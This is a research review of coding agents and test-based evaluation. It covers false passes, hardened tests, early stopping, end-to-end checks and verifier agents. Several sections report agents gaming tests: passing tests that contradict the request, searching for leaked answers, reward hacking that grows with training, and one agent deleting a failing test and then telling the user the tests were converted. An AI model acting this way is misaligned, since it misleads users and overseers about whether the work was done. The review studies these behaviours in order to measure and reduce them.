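Zhang and colleagues looked for wrong code among 1,854 different patches by the small model Qwen3.5-9B that had passed the hidden tests. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol judge each patch. A patch counted as a false pass only if both models judged it wrong and a script confirmed that it broke something. The script had to give the same output on the original code and the official fix, but a different output on the patch.

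By this rule, 484 of the patches (26.1%) were false passes. For instance, one pandas patch passed every test but ignored an option called `into`. For another 37.3%, the evidence was inconclusive.

The rule misses patches that only partly fix an issue, because those may not break anything that used to work. It may also count some sound patches as wrong. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the false passes without knowing the verdicts. One judged only 10 of them incorrect, and the other only 12.

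Zhang and colleagues hardened the tests by adding new ones made from the scripts. They kept a new test only if it accepted the original code, the official fix and every other passing patch that they had not classed as a false pass. They later dropped tests that rejected further patches, unless both models had judged those patches wrong.

This left 493 new tests on 143 tasks, and those tests rejected 264 of the 484 false passes. Another 81 tasks with false passes got no new tests, usually because the agent had produced no sound patch to check new tests against.

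Such filtering is necessary because models often write faulty tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports a defect rate of 61.9% in tests added by language models, and most of the tests meant to repair weak tasks failed on the official fix. The faults included wrong import paths and a check for the opposite of the documented behaviour. Using such a test as a reward would penalize correct work.

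Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 512 tasks with and without the new tests, three times each. On the 143 hardened tasks, the new tests lowered the average reward by about 13 points. To check whether the model was learning to avoid false passes or the grading was just stricter, they regraded patches from two of the runs without the new tests, this time including those tests. The reward fell by about as much. In the two comparisons, the model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the model trained without them.

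Scores on other tasks did not change detectably either. Both versions solved 62.6% of the held-out issues from SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Pro, they solved 57.3% with the new tests and 56.2% without them, a difference well within the variation between runs.

This is only weak evidence that hardening the tests is useless. The new tests covered about a quarter of the tasks, and in a sample of patches from training they caught only a quarter of the false passes. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so a model could write fewer wrong patches without scoring higher. A concurrent study with 4,889 tasks does report a gain from stricter tests, but it trained only one model under each condition.

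In the runs without the new tests, those tests would have rejected about 19% of the passing patches on the hardened tasks, and that share stayed roughly constant throughout training. The simple model predicts a constant share if wrong patches that slip through pass about as often as correct ones. The training was short, but it gives no sign that rewarding ordinary false passes makes them crowd out correct work.

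Overly strict tests had a clearer effect. Zhang and colleagues found that 55% of the tasks they judged had a test that rejects some correct fixes. In one such task, 30 of 40 attempts made the change requested in the issue and got no reward. The only rewarded attempt also changed a second feature that was not in the issue.

Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than models trained on the original tasks. The audit mainly removed or replaced tasks whose tests were too strict, but the two sets of tasks also differed in how many of their hardest tasks the agent could solve at all.

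### How readily models pass tests that contradict the request

SWE-Gym's false passes came mostly from gaps in the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how readily a model will violate a request to pass the tests. It uses altered tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. One variant changes the expected result of a single test so that it contradicts the written request. The other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. Agents were instructed to follow the request and to stop and report any faulty test.

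Only code that violates the request can pass here, so a pass can't come from an honest attempt that fell short. The gap between visible and hidden scores in SpecBench doesn't rule that out. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one changed result.

These rates depend heavily on the working conditions:

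| Change | Model and tasks | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions about faulty tests | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions about faulty tests | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| An option to hand the task to a person | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| An option to hand the task to a person | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

All four rows come from the variant with contradictory tests. The option to hand over the task had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, but it also reduced success on the original, solvable tasks. Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average rate across models from 33% to 38%, and success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. Feedback that helps an agent repair its code can therefore also lead it to satisfy the tests instead of doing what was requested.

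Some of these passes may be misunderstandings. An agent might assume that the test is a more up-to-date account of what the user wants than the written request. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 said that code contradicting the request was there for compatibility with older versions, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether this was an excuse or an error. The language model monitoring for cheating also accepted the explanation. Such monitors caught 42–65% of the violations on the SWE-bench tasks, so attempts that a monitor labels clean may still contain violations.

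The models in ImpossibleBench date from 2025. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested newer models on 20 difficult tasks from the large projects Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. Eight models from five Chinese developers attempted each task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. Gui removed the answers from the environment, blocked internet access, and recorded whether the agents looked for the answers anyway.

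At least one of the eight models did so on 18 of the 20 tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 met the criteria on only one task, and Gui considers its behaviour there ordinary engineering.

The searches could not succeed, so Gui's study measures attempts, not false passes. Some of the other behaviour Gui counted may have been legitimate research. The agents could read the code but not change it, so they could not try out a fix, and this may have encouraged them to search.

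Gui found more searching on harder tasks, while Zhong and colleagues found more violations on tasks whose original versions were easier. The two results are compatible because passing an impossible test in a large project may require much more understanding of the code than searching for an existing answer does.

### Does training cause the habit?

Gui calls the searching a "learned shortcut", picked up in training environments that leaked the answers. The study gave all the models the same scaffold, so the differences between them must come from the models or from chance. But the models differ in much more than their rewards, and neither Gui nor Zhong and colleagues varied the training. If Anthropic also trained Claude Opus 4.8 by rewarding passing tests, it may have removed the leaked answers from the environments or trained the model not to search for them. Gui's results don't show which.

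Experiments that vary the training support the claim better. *The Verification Horizon* offers the most useful comparison because it trained the same model on realistic software tasks with and without a monitor's penalty. As training without the monitor went on, the ordinary pass rate could stay high while the clean pass rate dropped sharply. The simple model predicts this late rise in shortcut use once a rewarded shortcut is no longer rare.

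The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem in an experiment with Qwen3-32B. Some training environments still contained later versions of the project, and the model tended to look at them to earn rewards. MiMo's developers updated the environments and say they repeatedly confirmed that their own model showed no reward hacking. In Gui's sealed environment, a later MiMo model, MiMo-V2.6-Flash, still searched for answers. It may have learned this from other training tasks or in some other way.

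Small models can carry a shortcut learned on one kind of task over to another. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained several models in an environment built to allow cheating, first on example solutions and then by reinforcement learning. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B then exploited the tests at a rate of 41%, up from 4% before this training. Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 3% after the examples to 17% after reinforcement learning, so the reward added to what the examples had taught. The increase varied widely between models trained in the same way.

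Training a model to behave well may not prevent it from later learning to reward hack. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) first trained gpt-oss-20b to follow a set of rules or values, then rewarded it in coding environments that it could exploit. The study concluded, based partly on ImpossibleBench tasks, that the earlier training did not prevent reward hacking. On another of the study's tests, gpt-oss-20b often took shortcuts even before the reward training began, so the new rewards cannot be the only cause.

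Experiments of this kind often make the shortcut easy to find. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) either used prompts that described how the evaluation worked or trained models on documents about it. This is a fair way to test whether rewards strengthen a known shortcut, but it doesn't show how often a model would discover one by itself.

Rewarding a model for passing tests in an environment with an easy shortcut very probably makes it use that shortcut more. Outsiders rarely know which environments a developer used, so it is uncertain how much of a commercial model's behaviour comes from such training. The evidence is weaker that the reward increases ordinary overfitting, in which an agent tries to solve the task and a weak test misses its mistakes. In the SWE-Gym runs, which are the most direct evidence, the share of false passes didn't grow.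 None of these experiments measured whether the reward teaches agents to stop early. The main evidence for that from training is Fu's own experience.

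## Whether agents stop too early once their tests pass

The claim that agents stop once their tests pass comes from Fu. The agents he was training guessed at the evaluation's tests, wrote a few easy ones and stopped when those passed. He says the problem tends to get worse as models get larger and more capable. In his experience, a crude loop that forces the agent to continue helps a lot, and so do better training examples.

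This practitioner's first-hand account of systems that outsiders rarely see is good evidence that some agents behave this way, because Fu could read the reasoning in which they planned for the evaluation. But it includes no counts or controlled comparison, so we can't tell from it how often this happens, how much work the agents leave undone, or whether the trend with model size is real.

Fu distinguishes this behaviour from reward hacking because the agent doesn't alter tests, hard-code expected values or tamper with the reward. He thinks the model forms an expectation of how it will be graded and does just enough to meet it. Some of the research he cites for this applies poorly to coding tasks. According to Fu, OpenAI found that training for capability alone made a model more likely to say it might be under evaluation. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment tests, which probe how a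 model behaves, but stayed at zero on capability tests, which are closer to coding tasks. His explanation could still hold, because a model can adapt to a grader without mentioning it.

### Stopping near a context limit

Agents can also stop early for reasons unrelated to tests. A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, and a long task may fill the window. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks too early as it approached this limit, which developers call "context anxiety". Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, saw the same model take shortcuts or leave tasks incomplete when it estimated that the window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. A reminder at the start of the prompt wasn't enough to prevent this, so Cognition added another at the end.

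Summarising the earlier conversation to free up space didn't fully solve the problem either. Anthropic had to restart the model with an empty context and a written handover describing the state of the work. When the company later ran the same scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer stopped early and the resets were no longer needed.

Reports of early stopping can therefore go out of date with the next model. The remedy also depends on the cause. An agent that stops because an easy test has passed may need a better test, but one that stops because it expects to run out of context may need its context cleared instead.

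### What agents do after a pass

In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang and colleagues analysed about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified. To replay a run, they restored the project to its original state, executed the agent's recorded commands in order without calling the model, and saved the patch after each command. In newer runs, they saved the patches while the agent worked. They then scored the intermediate patches with hidden tests to find when a patch became correct, whether a later edit broke it, and how much the agent spent afterwards. The final patch matched the original record in 4,009 of 4,012 runs, although this doesn't prove that every intermediate patch did.

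The researchers counted a pass when the agent ran the project's test program on changed code and the output showed successes and no failures. They ran the main model, Qwen3.6-27B, in two scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line, while SWE-agent adds a file viewer, an editor, and a prompt to review the work before submitting.

In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B got a passing result in 60% of its runs. It then ran 18 more commands, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup, which accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80–87% of those runs, it submitted the patch it already had. In SWE-agent, it got a passing result in 90% of runs, and 66% of the cost of those runs came afterwards.

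When the model's tests first passed, Yang and colleagues also asked whether it would submit now. It agreed in only 6–7% of 439 cases. Mostly it ignored the question and issued another command to check its work. In 61–72% of the cases where it carried on, its patch already passed the hidden tests. The standard prompt tells the agent to test edge cases before finishing. Replacing that with an instruction to submit once the relevant tests passed cut costs by only 8.4%, or about one step per run.

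Two other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, got a passing result in fewer than half of their runs, and about 40% of the cost of those runs came after the pass. Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.7-Flash and two Gemma models got a passing result in at most 6% of runs. Qwen3-Coder checked its fixes with its own scripts, and the count excludes those checks.

*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) instead measured the delay in stopping from the first patch that passed the hidden tests. Its five models included two commercial ones, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. In runs on SWE-bench Verified that ended with a correct patch, Haiku typically took 10 more steps after first reaching one, and Luna took 6. The two open models at the centre of the study typically took 35% to 60% of their steps after the first correct patch, depending on the model and benchmark. Agents spent most of these steps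 checking their work or exploring the project.

Some of this checking is reasonable, since the agent has no confirmation that its patch is correct. But in 1–8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent kept working, broke the patch and submitted a wrong one.

Both studies contradict the general claim that agents stop as soon as their tests pass, but not Fu, who was describing other agents. Yang and colleagues used open models and turned off extended reasoning where they could, so their results may not apply to the large models Fu was training. Cim and colleagues report delays only for runs that succeeded, so those delays don't show how often an agent quits with the work unfinished.

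### What an earlier stop would cost

To examine whether the work agents do after their tests pass is worthwhile, Yang and colleagues tested simple rules that would have ended recorded runs sooner. One rule stops a run the first time the tests pass, and another waits until they have passed twice on the same patch. Because the rules change nothing before the stop, the researchers could compare the patch at that point with the one the agent submitted in the same run.

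They break the effect on the share of issues solved into three parts:

change in share solved = −*r* × *u* × *δ*

Here *r* is the share of all runs that the rule stops, and *u* is the share of stopped runs in which the agent would have ended with a different patch if it had continued. *δ* is the net repair per change. Among the runs where the patch would have changed, it is the share in which a wrong patch would become correct minus the share in which a correct one would become wrong. The formula has a minus sign because a stopped run misses those repairs.

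For Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent, the rule that waits for two passes would stop 88% of runs (*r* = 0.88). In 40% of these, the agent would later have changed its patch (*u* = 0.40), and those changes would have raised the share of correct patches among them by a net 8 percentage points (*δ* = 0.08). Stopping therefore lowers the overall share of solved issues by 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08 = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

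In mini-SWE-agent, *δ* was almost the same at 0.07, but the agent changed its patch in only 10% of the stopped runs. Even if the rule stopped every run, the loss would be 0.10 × 0.07, or 0.7 points. The measured loss across all runs was 0.3 points. The scaffolds differed mainly in how often the agent revised a patch after its tests passed. A developer can measure *r* and *u* from ordinary runs but needs hidden tests to measure *δ*.

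| Model and scaffold | Rule stops after | Cost saved | Change in issues solved, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent (386 new runs) | Two passes | 22.8% | −1.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | First pass | 59.9% | −5.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | Two passes | 54.2% | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | First pass | 19.0% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | Two passes | 13.5% | +0.9 |

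DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained from stopping because its later edits broke more patches than they repaired, which makes *δ* negative.

The first row comes from a replication for which Yang and colleagues had set the criteria in advance. They used a non-inferiority test, which would count the rule as safe only if the 95% confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than 2 points. The estimated loss was 1.0 point, but the interval extended beyond the 2-point limit. The rule reliably saves about 23% of the cost, though its effect on quality is uncertain.

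An earlier analysis of the same runs had met the criterion, but it missed some edits that agents had staged for commit in Git, and so scored some finished patches as empty. Correcting this error changed the estimate from no loss to a loss of 1.0 point.

Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen3.6-27B on examples from its own runs that ended at the second pass. Averaged over six training runs, the cost fell by 30% and the share of issues solved fell by 1.2 percentage points, though again they couldn't rule out a loss above 2 points. When the training examples ended at random earlier points, the model learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of the issues. Training examples can evidently cause severe early stopping, but they did not test whether rewarding a model for passing tests has the same effect.

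### False passes that more work did not repair

The replays also show that in mini-SWE-agent, 25–34% of the Qwen3.6-27B runs with a passing test result got it on a patch that failed the hidden tests. Only 2–6% of the runs with a passing result got it on a wrong patch and later reached a correct one. The agent thus repaired between 6% and 24% of its false passes, even though it usually ran many more commands afterward.

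So early stopping explains few of these agents' false passes. Most of the wrong patches would have been wrong whether the agent stopped immediately or 18 commands later. A scaffold that only made the agent work longer would mostly add cost, because a test that misses a fault will miss it again on the next run.

This is compatible with Luo and colleagues' finding that continued work raised accuracy on TerminalBench. Most of that gain probably came from agents fixing errors that their checks had exposed. Yang and colleagues started after the agent had passed its tests, so it had no failing test to work on.

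More thorough work after the tests pass can help somewhat. In SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B ran the project's tests 12–16 times per run, compared with 4–9 times in mini-SWE-agent. Between the point when the tests first passed and the end of the run, 24 wrong patches became correct and 3 correct ones became wrong. Stopping when the tests first passed would therefore have meant 21 fewer correct patches in 386 runs, a loss of 5.4 percentage points. SWE-agent also solved more issues overall, at 2.6 times the cost, though the scaffolds differ in other ways besides how long the agent keeps checking.

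Choosing the right tests helped only a little. In about half of 893 runs, the agent's first passing test run included the module or file that contained the hidden tests for the issue. Of those patches, 72% passed the hidden tests, compared with 60% when the agent had run other tests from the project. The other 28% failed even though the agent had run the right module or file, since the test that would expose the fault had usually not been added yet.

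These findings apply to passing tests that mostly came with the project, while the agents Fu describes stopped after passing easy tests they had written themselves. Yang and colleagues came closer to his case in another comparison, where they also counted running a Python script without an error as a pass. Stopping Qwen3.6-27B at the first such pass reduced the share of issues solved by 8.7 points, and waiting for two passes on the same patch reduced it by 5.7. A script that runs without errors is weaker evidence than a project's test suite, and continuing to work after such a pass was more often worthwhile.

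The tasks were also small repairs in established Python projects. A complete fix often takes only a few lines, so an agent may have little left to do after making it. When the request is for a whole application, passing tests may cover one feature while several others don't exist yet, so some scaffolds give the agent a list of features it must complete.

### Larger tasks with several stages

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) studied work on that scale in *Multi-step SWE*. Each of their 69 tasks is a series of 5 to 15 requests, such as moving a Lua interpreter written in Java from one version of the language to the next. The agent has two to four hours for each request and starts from the code it left after the previous one. Many requests come with public checks that the agent can run, but the verifier mostly uses separate, hidden test cases.

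The strongest of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, completed whole tasks in 18.5% of attempts. This low rate alone is weak evidence of early stopping, because an attempt counts only if every request in the chain succeeds. An agent with an independent 85% chance on each of ten requests would complete the chain only about 20% of the time. However, Zeng and colleagues also report that failing agents often stopped early and claimed success after checking their work only against their own expectations. This closely resembles Fu's description and involves current models on long tasks. But it is an observation about failed runs, and it doesn't show whether more time would have rescued them. Testing that would require making the agents continue, with and without better tests.

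*FeatureArc* (2026) reports that, in a benchmark where features develop over several stages, the agent's last run of its own tests passed in 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. The gap was also small when comparing attempts at the same stage of the same task, which controls for difficulty. Of these attempts, 52.9% succeeded after a final pass and 47.9% after a final failure.

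These shares imply that about 77% of successful stages ended on a pass (*a* in the formula for what a pass is worth), as did about 70% of unsuccessful ones (*b*). Because the two rates are so close, a pass is almost no evidence that a stage succeeded.

The shares also imply that in about 35% of all stages, the agent stopped with its own tests passing but the requested behaviour still wrong or missing. These agents stopped too early in the sense that their work wasn't done. But the figures don't show how long they continued after their tests first passed, so some may have kept checking for a long time, as Qwen3.6-27B did, without finding the fault.

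Errors carried over from one stage to the next made the agents' own tests even less reliable. After a failed stage, only 24.5% of the stages that ended with those tests passing also passed the hidden tests. The agents hardly changed how they worked after a failure. For the nine that ran in Claude Code, the typical number of tool calls was only 4–18% higher after a failed stage than after a successful one, and Claude Opus 5.5 used about 15% of its calls for testing in both cases. Presumably the agents' own tests had not revealed the earlier failure.

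### A second look before submission

If agents often submit too soon, a check just before the end should help. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) compared checks at different points in the agent's work. At the chosen steps, the agent proposes several next actions and a verifier selects one. In the preliminary experiment, the model MiniMax-M2.7 served as both agent and verifier on all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, and another model labelled the phases of the work.

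| Steps with a check | Share of steps checked | Issues solved | Cost relative to no checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| While testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| While finishing up | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

Checking only while the agent was finishing up gave the best result of these options and cost much less than checking every step. Runs averaged 47.7 steps instead of 46.4, so the checks may sometimes have led the agent to keep working instead of submitting. The 1.29 figure excludes the cost of labelling the phases.

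However, the gain of 1.1 points comes from a single run, and the three runs without checks had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the difference may be due to chance. At most, the experiment suggests that if only a few checks are possible, the end of a run is a sensible place for them. It gives no evidence that submitting too early causes many of the failures on small repairs, though a better verifier might find more such cases.

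Zou and colleagues then trained a small verifier to pick which steps need a comparison. It raised MiniMax-M2.7's average from 75.5% to 77.2% at 9% extra cost, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 72.6% to 74.3% at 13%. With both models, it intervened in fewer than 4% of steps, at any point in the run. The verifier chooses among commands and does not test the finished program.

### False claims of success in real sessions

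Benchmarks can't show how often agents give users unfinished work and present it as complete. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) looked for this in about 8,600 real sessions from Transluce's own staff and a public collection called SWE-chat. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the agent had led the user to believe the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the record supported. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it.

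Severe cases occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's. In one case, an agent that was supposed to convert a set of integration tests deleted a failing test, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user that the tests had been converted.

The 1.8% counts only severe false claims, meaning those that were blatant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into production. In a milder example from the judge's published instructions, an agent listed a navigation link as "verified working" on a page it couldn't see because the page required a login. Transluce treats that as overselling, but not as severe. The difference between the two collections is hard to interpret because the users, tasks and models all varied.

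Early stopping and overselling only partly overlap. Transluce doesn't count it as overselling when an agent stops halfway and honestly reports what is missing, or when it accurately reports that its tests passed, even if the tests are too weak to reveal that the program is wrong. Many of the false passes in the benchmark studies would fall into the second group, so the rate of unfinished work could be much higher than the rate of overselling.

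## Checking the running program the way a user would

An agent may list a navigation link as "verified working" when it can't see the page the link is on. It could find out whether the link works by logging in and clicking it. An end-to-end check does the same for the whole request, comparing what the finished program does with what the user asked for.

### A booking form, step by step

Suppose a user asks for a web page where people can book places at a workshop. There are 20 places, nobody may book more than four, the page must show how many are left, and bookings must survive a restart. When the agent says it has finished, a check of this invented program could go as follows:

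1. Start the program with the command in its instructions and an empty database. The page should open and show 20 places left.
2. Enter a name and an email address in the browser, ask for three places and press the button.
3. Read the screen, which should confirm the booking and show 17 places left.
4. Look in the database. It should contain one booking for three places, with the name and address as typed.
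5. Ask for five places. The page should refuse, and the database should still contain one booking.
6. Stop the program, start it again and reload the page. It should still show 17 places left.
7. Go through the request sentence by sentence and match each requirement to something observed in the earlier steps.

Now suppose the form and the server use different names for the number of places. The form contains this field:

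```html
<input type="number" name="seats">
```

The server reads the number like this:

```python
places = int(form.get("places", 1))
```

The browser sends `seats`, but the server looks for `places`, finds nothing and defaults to 1. A visitor who asks for three places gets one. A unit test of the page checks that the number field exists, and a unit test of the server supplies `places` itself and gets the right booking, so both pass. Someone who books three places in the browser sees 19 places left instead of 17. If the page calculates that number from what the visitor typed, it shows 17, and the fault is visible only in the database.

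The first step catches a missing package or a start command that doesn't work. The restart catches a program that keeps its bookings only in memory and loses them when it stops. Narrower tests could catch some of these faults, but unit tests often supply their own inputs and replace other parts of the program with stand-ins, so they miss faults in the connections between parts.

The check also misses a lot. Two people who press the button at the same moment might both get the last place, and a check with one visitor in one browser will never find that bug. The form might also reject a name with an apostrophe, or let anyone read other people's bookings. If the agent takes "nobody may book more than four" as a limit on each booking, one person can book four places twice, and the fifth step still passes. The faulty Django patch that flushed the output after every write would probably also look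 right in a terminal.

*Your coding agent should watch its own work run* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes a similar routine. The developer names the workflows relevant to a change, including what the page shows when a search finds nothing. The agent goes through each one in a live browser, taking a screenshot at every step. The developer then looks at the screenshots instead of relying on the agent's summary. The account also recommends approving the agent's observation steps in advance, because people stop running a check that needs their permission every few clicks. For visual design, Anthropic suggests letting the agent compare a screenshot with the intended design and adjust the page, which normally takes two or three rounds.

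### How often agents skip the user's path

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 61 tasks in existing software projects. Its benchmark, FeatureLoop, starts each task with a rough request and adds requirements in stages. In the drawing program Excalidraw, for instance, the agent must first create connected shapes and later make the connecting lines reroute when the user drags a shape. Everything requested earlier must still work at the end.

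In the main setting, the benchmark tested the program after each stage and described up to two failures to the agent as a user would see them. The agent had at most two chances per stage to fix them. Of 732 runs, 263 failed. Feng and colleagues reviewed all the failed runs and found that in 198 (75.3%), the agent had either omitted a relevant check of the user's path or tested a helper function or stand-in instead. One agent tested an internal routine for merging data while the live service kept using the old behaviour.

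The 75.3% covers only failed runs, so it doesn't show that end-to-end checks would have saved three quarters of them. Agents that did check the right path may have fixed their mistakes and succeeded, which would have kept them out of the sample. Feng and colleagues didn't review successful runs the same way, so agents may often have skipped the check in those too.

The main causes of failure support a more cautious estimate of what such checks could find. In 57 runs (21.7%), the agent had written the required code, but the real interface didn't use it. In another 69 (26.2%), the agent's changes stopped the program from building, starting or running along the user's path. Anyone who tried to use the program would probably notice most cases of both kinds of fault. In 70 more (26.6%), the program ran but did something slightly wrong, such as returning results in the wrong order. Whether a check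 finds that kind of error depends on what the checker tries.

Agents also need to recheck earlier features, because new work can break them. In a chat application called NextChat, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage, then introduced an error in the second that stopped the program from processing messages. The error remained through the last four stages while the agent added profiles, themes and other features, and the final program met one of six requirements. Across all models, 642 requirements passed at least once and were rechecked at a later stage, where 73 of them (11.4%) failed.

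Agents also differ in whether they run their own work. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, six models each built the same task-management service 15 times and could run commands as they worked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always ran the finished demo, while Gemini 2.5 Flash never did. When Gemini received exact interface definitions instead of a prose description, the share of required web routes it implemented rose from 33% to 100%, but it still never ran the demo. These models are no longer current, and running a demo is only a minimal check, since an agent can run one without comparing the output with the request.

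### A list of features that start out failing

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a scaffold that builds end-to-end checks into a long project. The company asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a copy of its chat site, claude.ai, over many sessions, each starting with an empty context. Claude often tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. Later in the project, Claude would start a new session, see that earlier sessions had made progress, and declare the job done. Visible progress, rather than a passing test, triggered this early stopping.

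In the new scaffold, the first session expands the user's prompt into a list of over 200 features. Each entry gives the steps a user would take and has a `passes` field that starts as false. For the "New Chat" button, the steps are to open the main page, click the button, and check that a new conversation opens and appears in the sidebar. The first session also writes a script that starts the server and a log for later sessions to read.

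Each later session follows the same routine:

1. Read the log, the history of changes and the feature list.
2. Start the server, open a chat, send a message and check that a reply arrives.
3. Choose the most important feature that doesn't yet pass, and build only that.
4. Test the feature as a user would, and only then change its `passes` field to true.
5. Save the code and update the log.

The second step keeps the agent from building on an application that an earlier session broke, as happened in NextChat. The list also defines completion by what a user can do, so a half-finished project contains a clear record of what is missing.

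But the agent still judges its own work. Before Anthropic told it to test as a user would, Claude ran unit tests or sent requests to the server from the command line, but missed that some features didn't work end to end. With explicit instructions and Puppeteer, a tool for controlling a browser, it found bugs that weren't obvious from the code. Anthropic calls the improvement dramatic, but its post gives no success rates or costs. Claude couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes through Puppeteer, and features that relied on those boxes tended to have more bugs.

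### A separate agent that tries the program

In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026) of Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work even when a person can see it is mediocre, so he moved the final judgement to a separate agent. His scaffold has a planner, which turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification; a builder, which writes the code; and an evaluator, which judges the result.

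In the first version, the builder worked on one feature at a time. Before each stage, the builder and the evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done. The level editor of a game-making program had 27 such criteria. The evaluator then clicked through the running application with Playwright, another tool for controlling a browser, and also tested its API and database state. It scored the product's depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and sent the work back with a report if any score fell below a fixed threshold.

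Rajasekaran asked for the game-making program in a single sentence, first from Opus 4.5 alone and then from the whole scaffold. The model alone produced an application that looked reasonable, but the game's characters didn't respond to the player's input because the code connecting them to the running game was broken. The scaffold produced a game he could play, although his character overlapped with a platform and then reached a wall too high to jump. The scaffold's run cost more than 20 times as much. The evaluator had reported many specific faults during the build, including one in the tool for filling a rectangle and one in the route for reordering frames, according to *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, a summary of the post.

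For Opus 4.6, a stronger model, Rajasekaran removed the stages and had the evaluator examine the application after the builder finished. One run, which built a browser-based music production program, took about four hours, most of it spent building, and cost about $124. The builder had tested its own work, but the evaluator found that several central features were display-only. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no controls. After another round of building, the record button turned on and off but didn't record from the microphone, and users still couldn't split a clip or resize it by dragging its edge.

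Here the evaluator caught faulty code and also caught the builder stopping early, with the program unfinished. Tests that the builder derives from its own code are unlikely to reveal a feature it never wrote. The evaluator found the missing features by comparing the running program with the specification.

Anthropic reports that in early runs the evaluator found real problems but then produced reasons to approve the work anyway, and seldom tried unusual cases. Several times, Rajasekaran read its logs for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. The evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in features buried deep in the program. It also couldn't hear, so its feedback on the music was of limited use.

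Both posts are a developer's case reports on its own model, covering a handful of applications. They show that an agent can find important faults by using a program, but not how often it does so. Rajasekaran's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the end-to-end checks, because the scaffold added a planner, staged work and a far larger budget along with the evaluator. He found the evaluator unnecessary on tasks that Opus 4.6 could already do reliably, though it still helped with harder parts of a build.

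A fairer comparison would give the same builder the same budget and vary only whether the evaluator runs the program or just reads its code. Wang and colleagues came closer to this when they told a coding agent to run its finished program on extra cases, but the gains were small, and the size of the effect is still unclear.

In FeatureLoop, 64.1% of runs succeeded when agents received reports of visible failures, compared with 51.6% when they had to find the failures themselves. The reports came from the benchmark's own tests, and the agents that received them also had more turns and used 47.2% more tokens. Agents would therefore probably gain less than 12.5 points from checks they design and run themselves.

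### Cost, unreliable runs and weakened tests

Browser checks are slow because someone has to start the servers, log in and get the application into the right state first. Phoenix, in *Put Browser Verification at the End of the Agent Loop*, therefore saves them for a stable version of the code rather than running them on every intermediate edit. This seems right for a small change. In a long project, though, waiting until the end would leave a fault like NextChat's in place for several rounds of work, so checking after each feature is a better compromise.

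The runs can also fail for reasons unrelated to the code. If each of ten browser steps works 99% of the time, a correct program passes all ten only about 90% of the time. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, examined 300 consecutive reports from a prototype that wrote and repaired browser tests for a business application with several hundred elements per screen. Timeouts appeared in 120 reports, and the page or browser closed unexpectedly in 48. The system produced no runnable test in 113.

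A scaffold can limit the damage by recording such a run as "unknown", as Gao does for tests that never ran, and retrying from a clean state a fixed number of times. Some of Lee's timeouts happened because the system waited for network activity to stop before treating the page as ready, which works poorly on pages that keep loading data. Waiting for the specific button or table the next step needs should be more reliable.

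An end-to-end check does little to locate a fault. If a page shows 19 places instead of 17, the fault could be in the form, the server, the database or the calculation. Recording what passes between these parts narrows the search. If the browser sent three places and the database stored one, the mistake lies somewhere between them. When an agent finds a fault by hand, Simon Willison, a co-creator of Django, has it reproduce the fault in a failing test before fixing it. The test can also be rerun later as a quick check.

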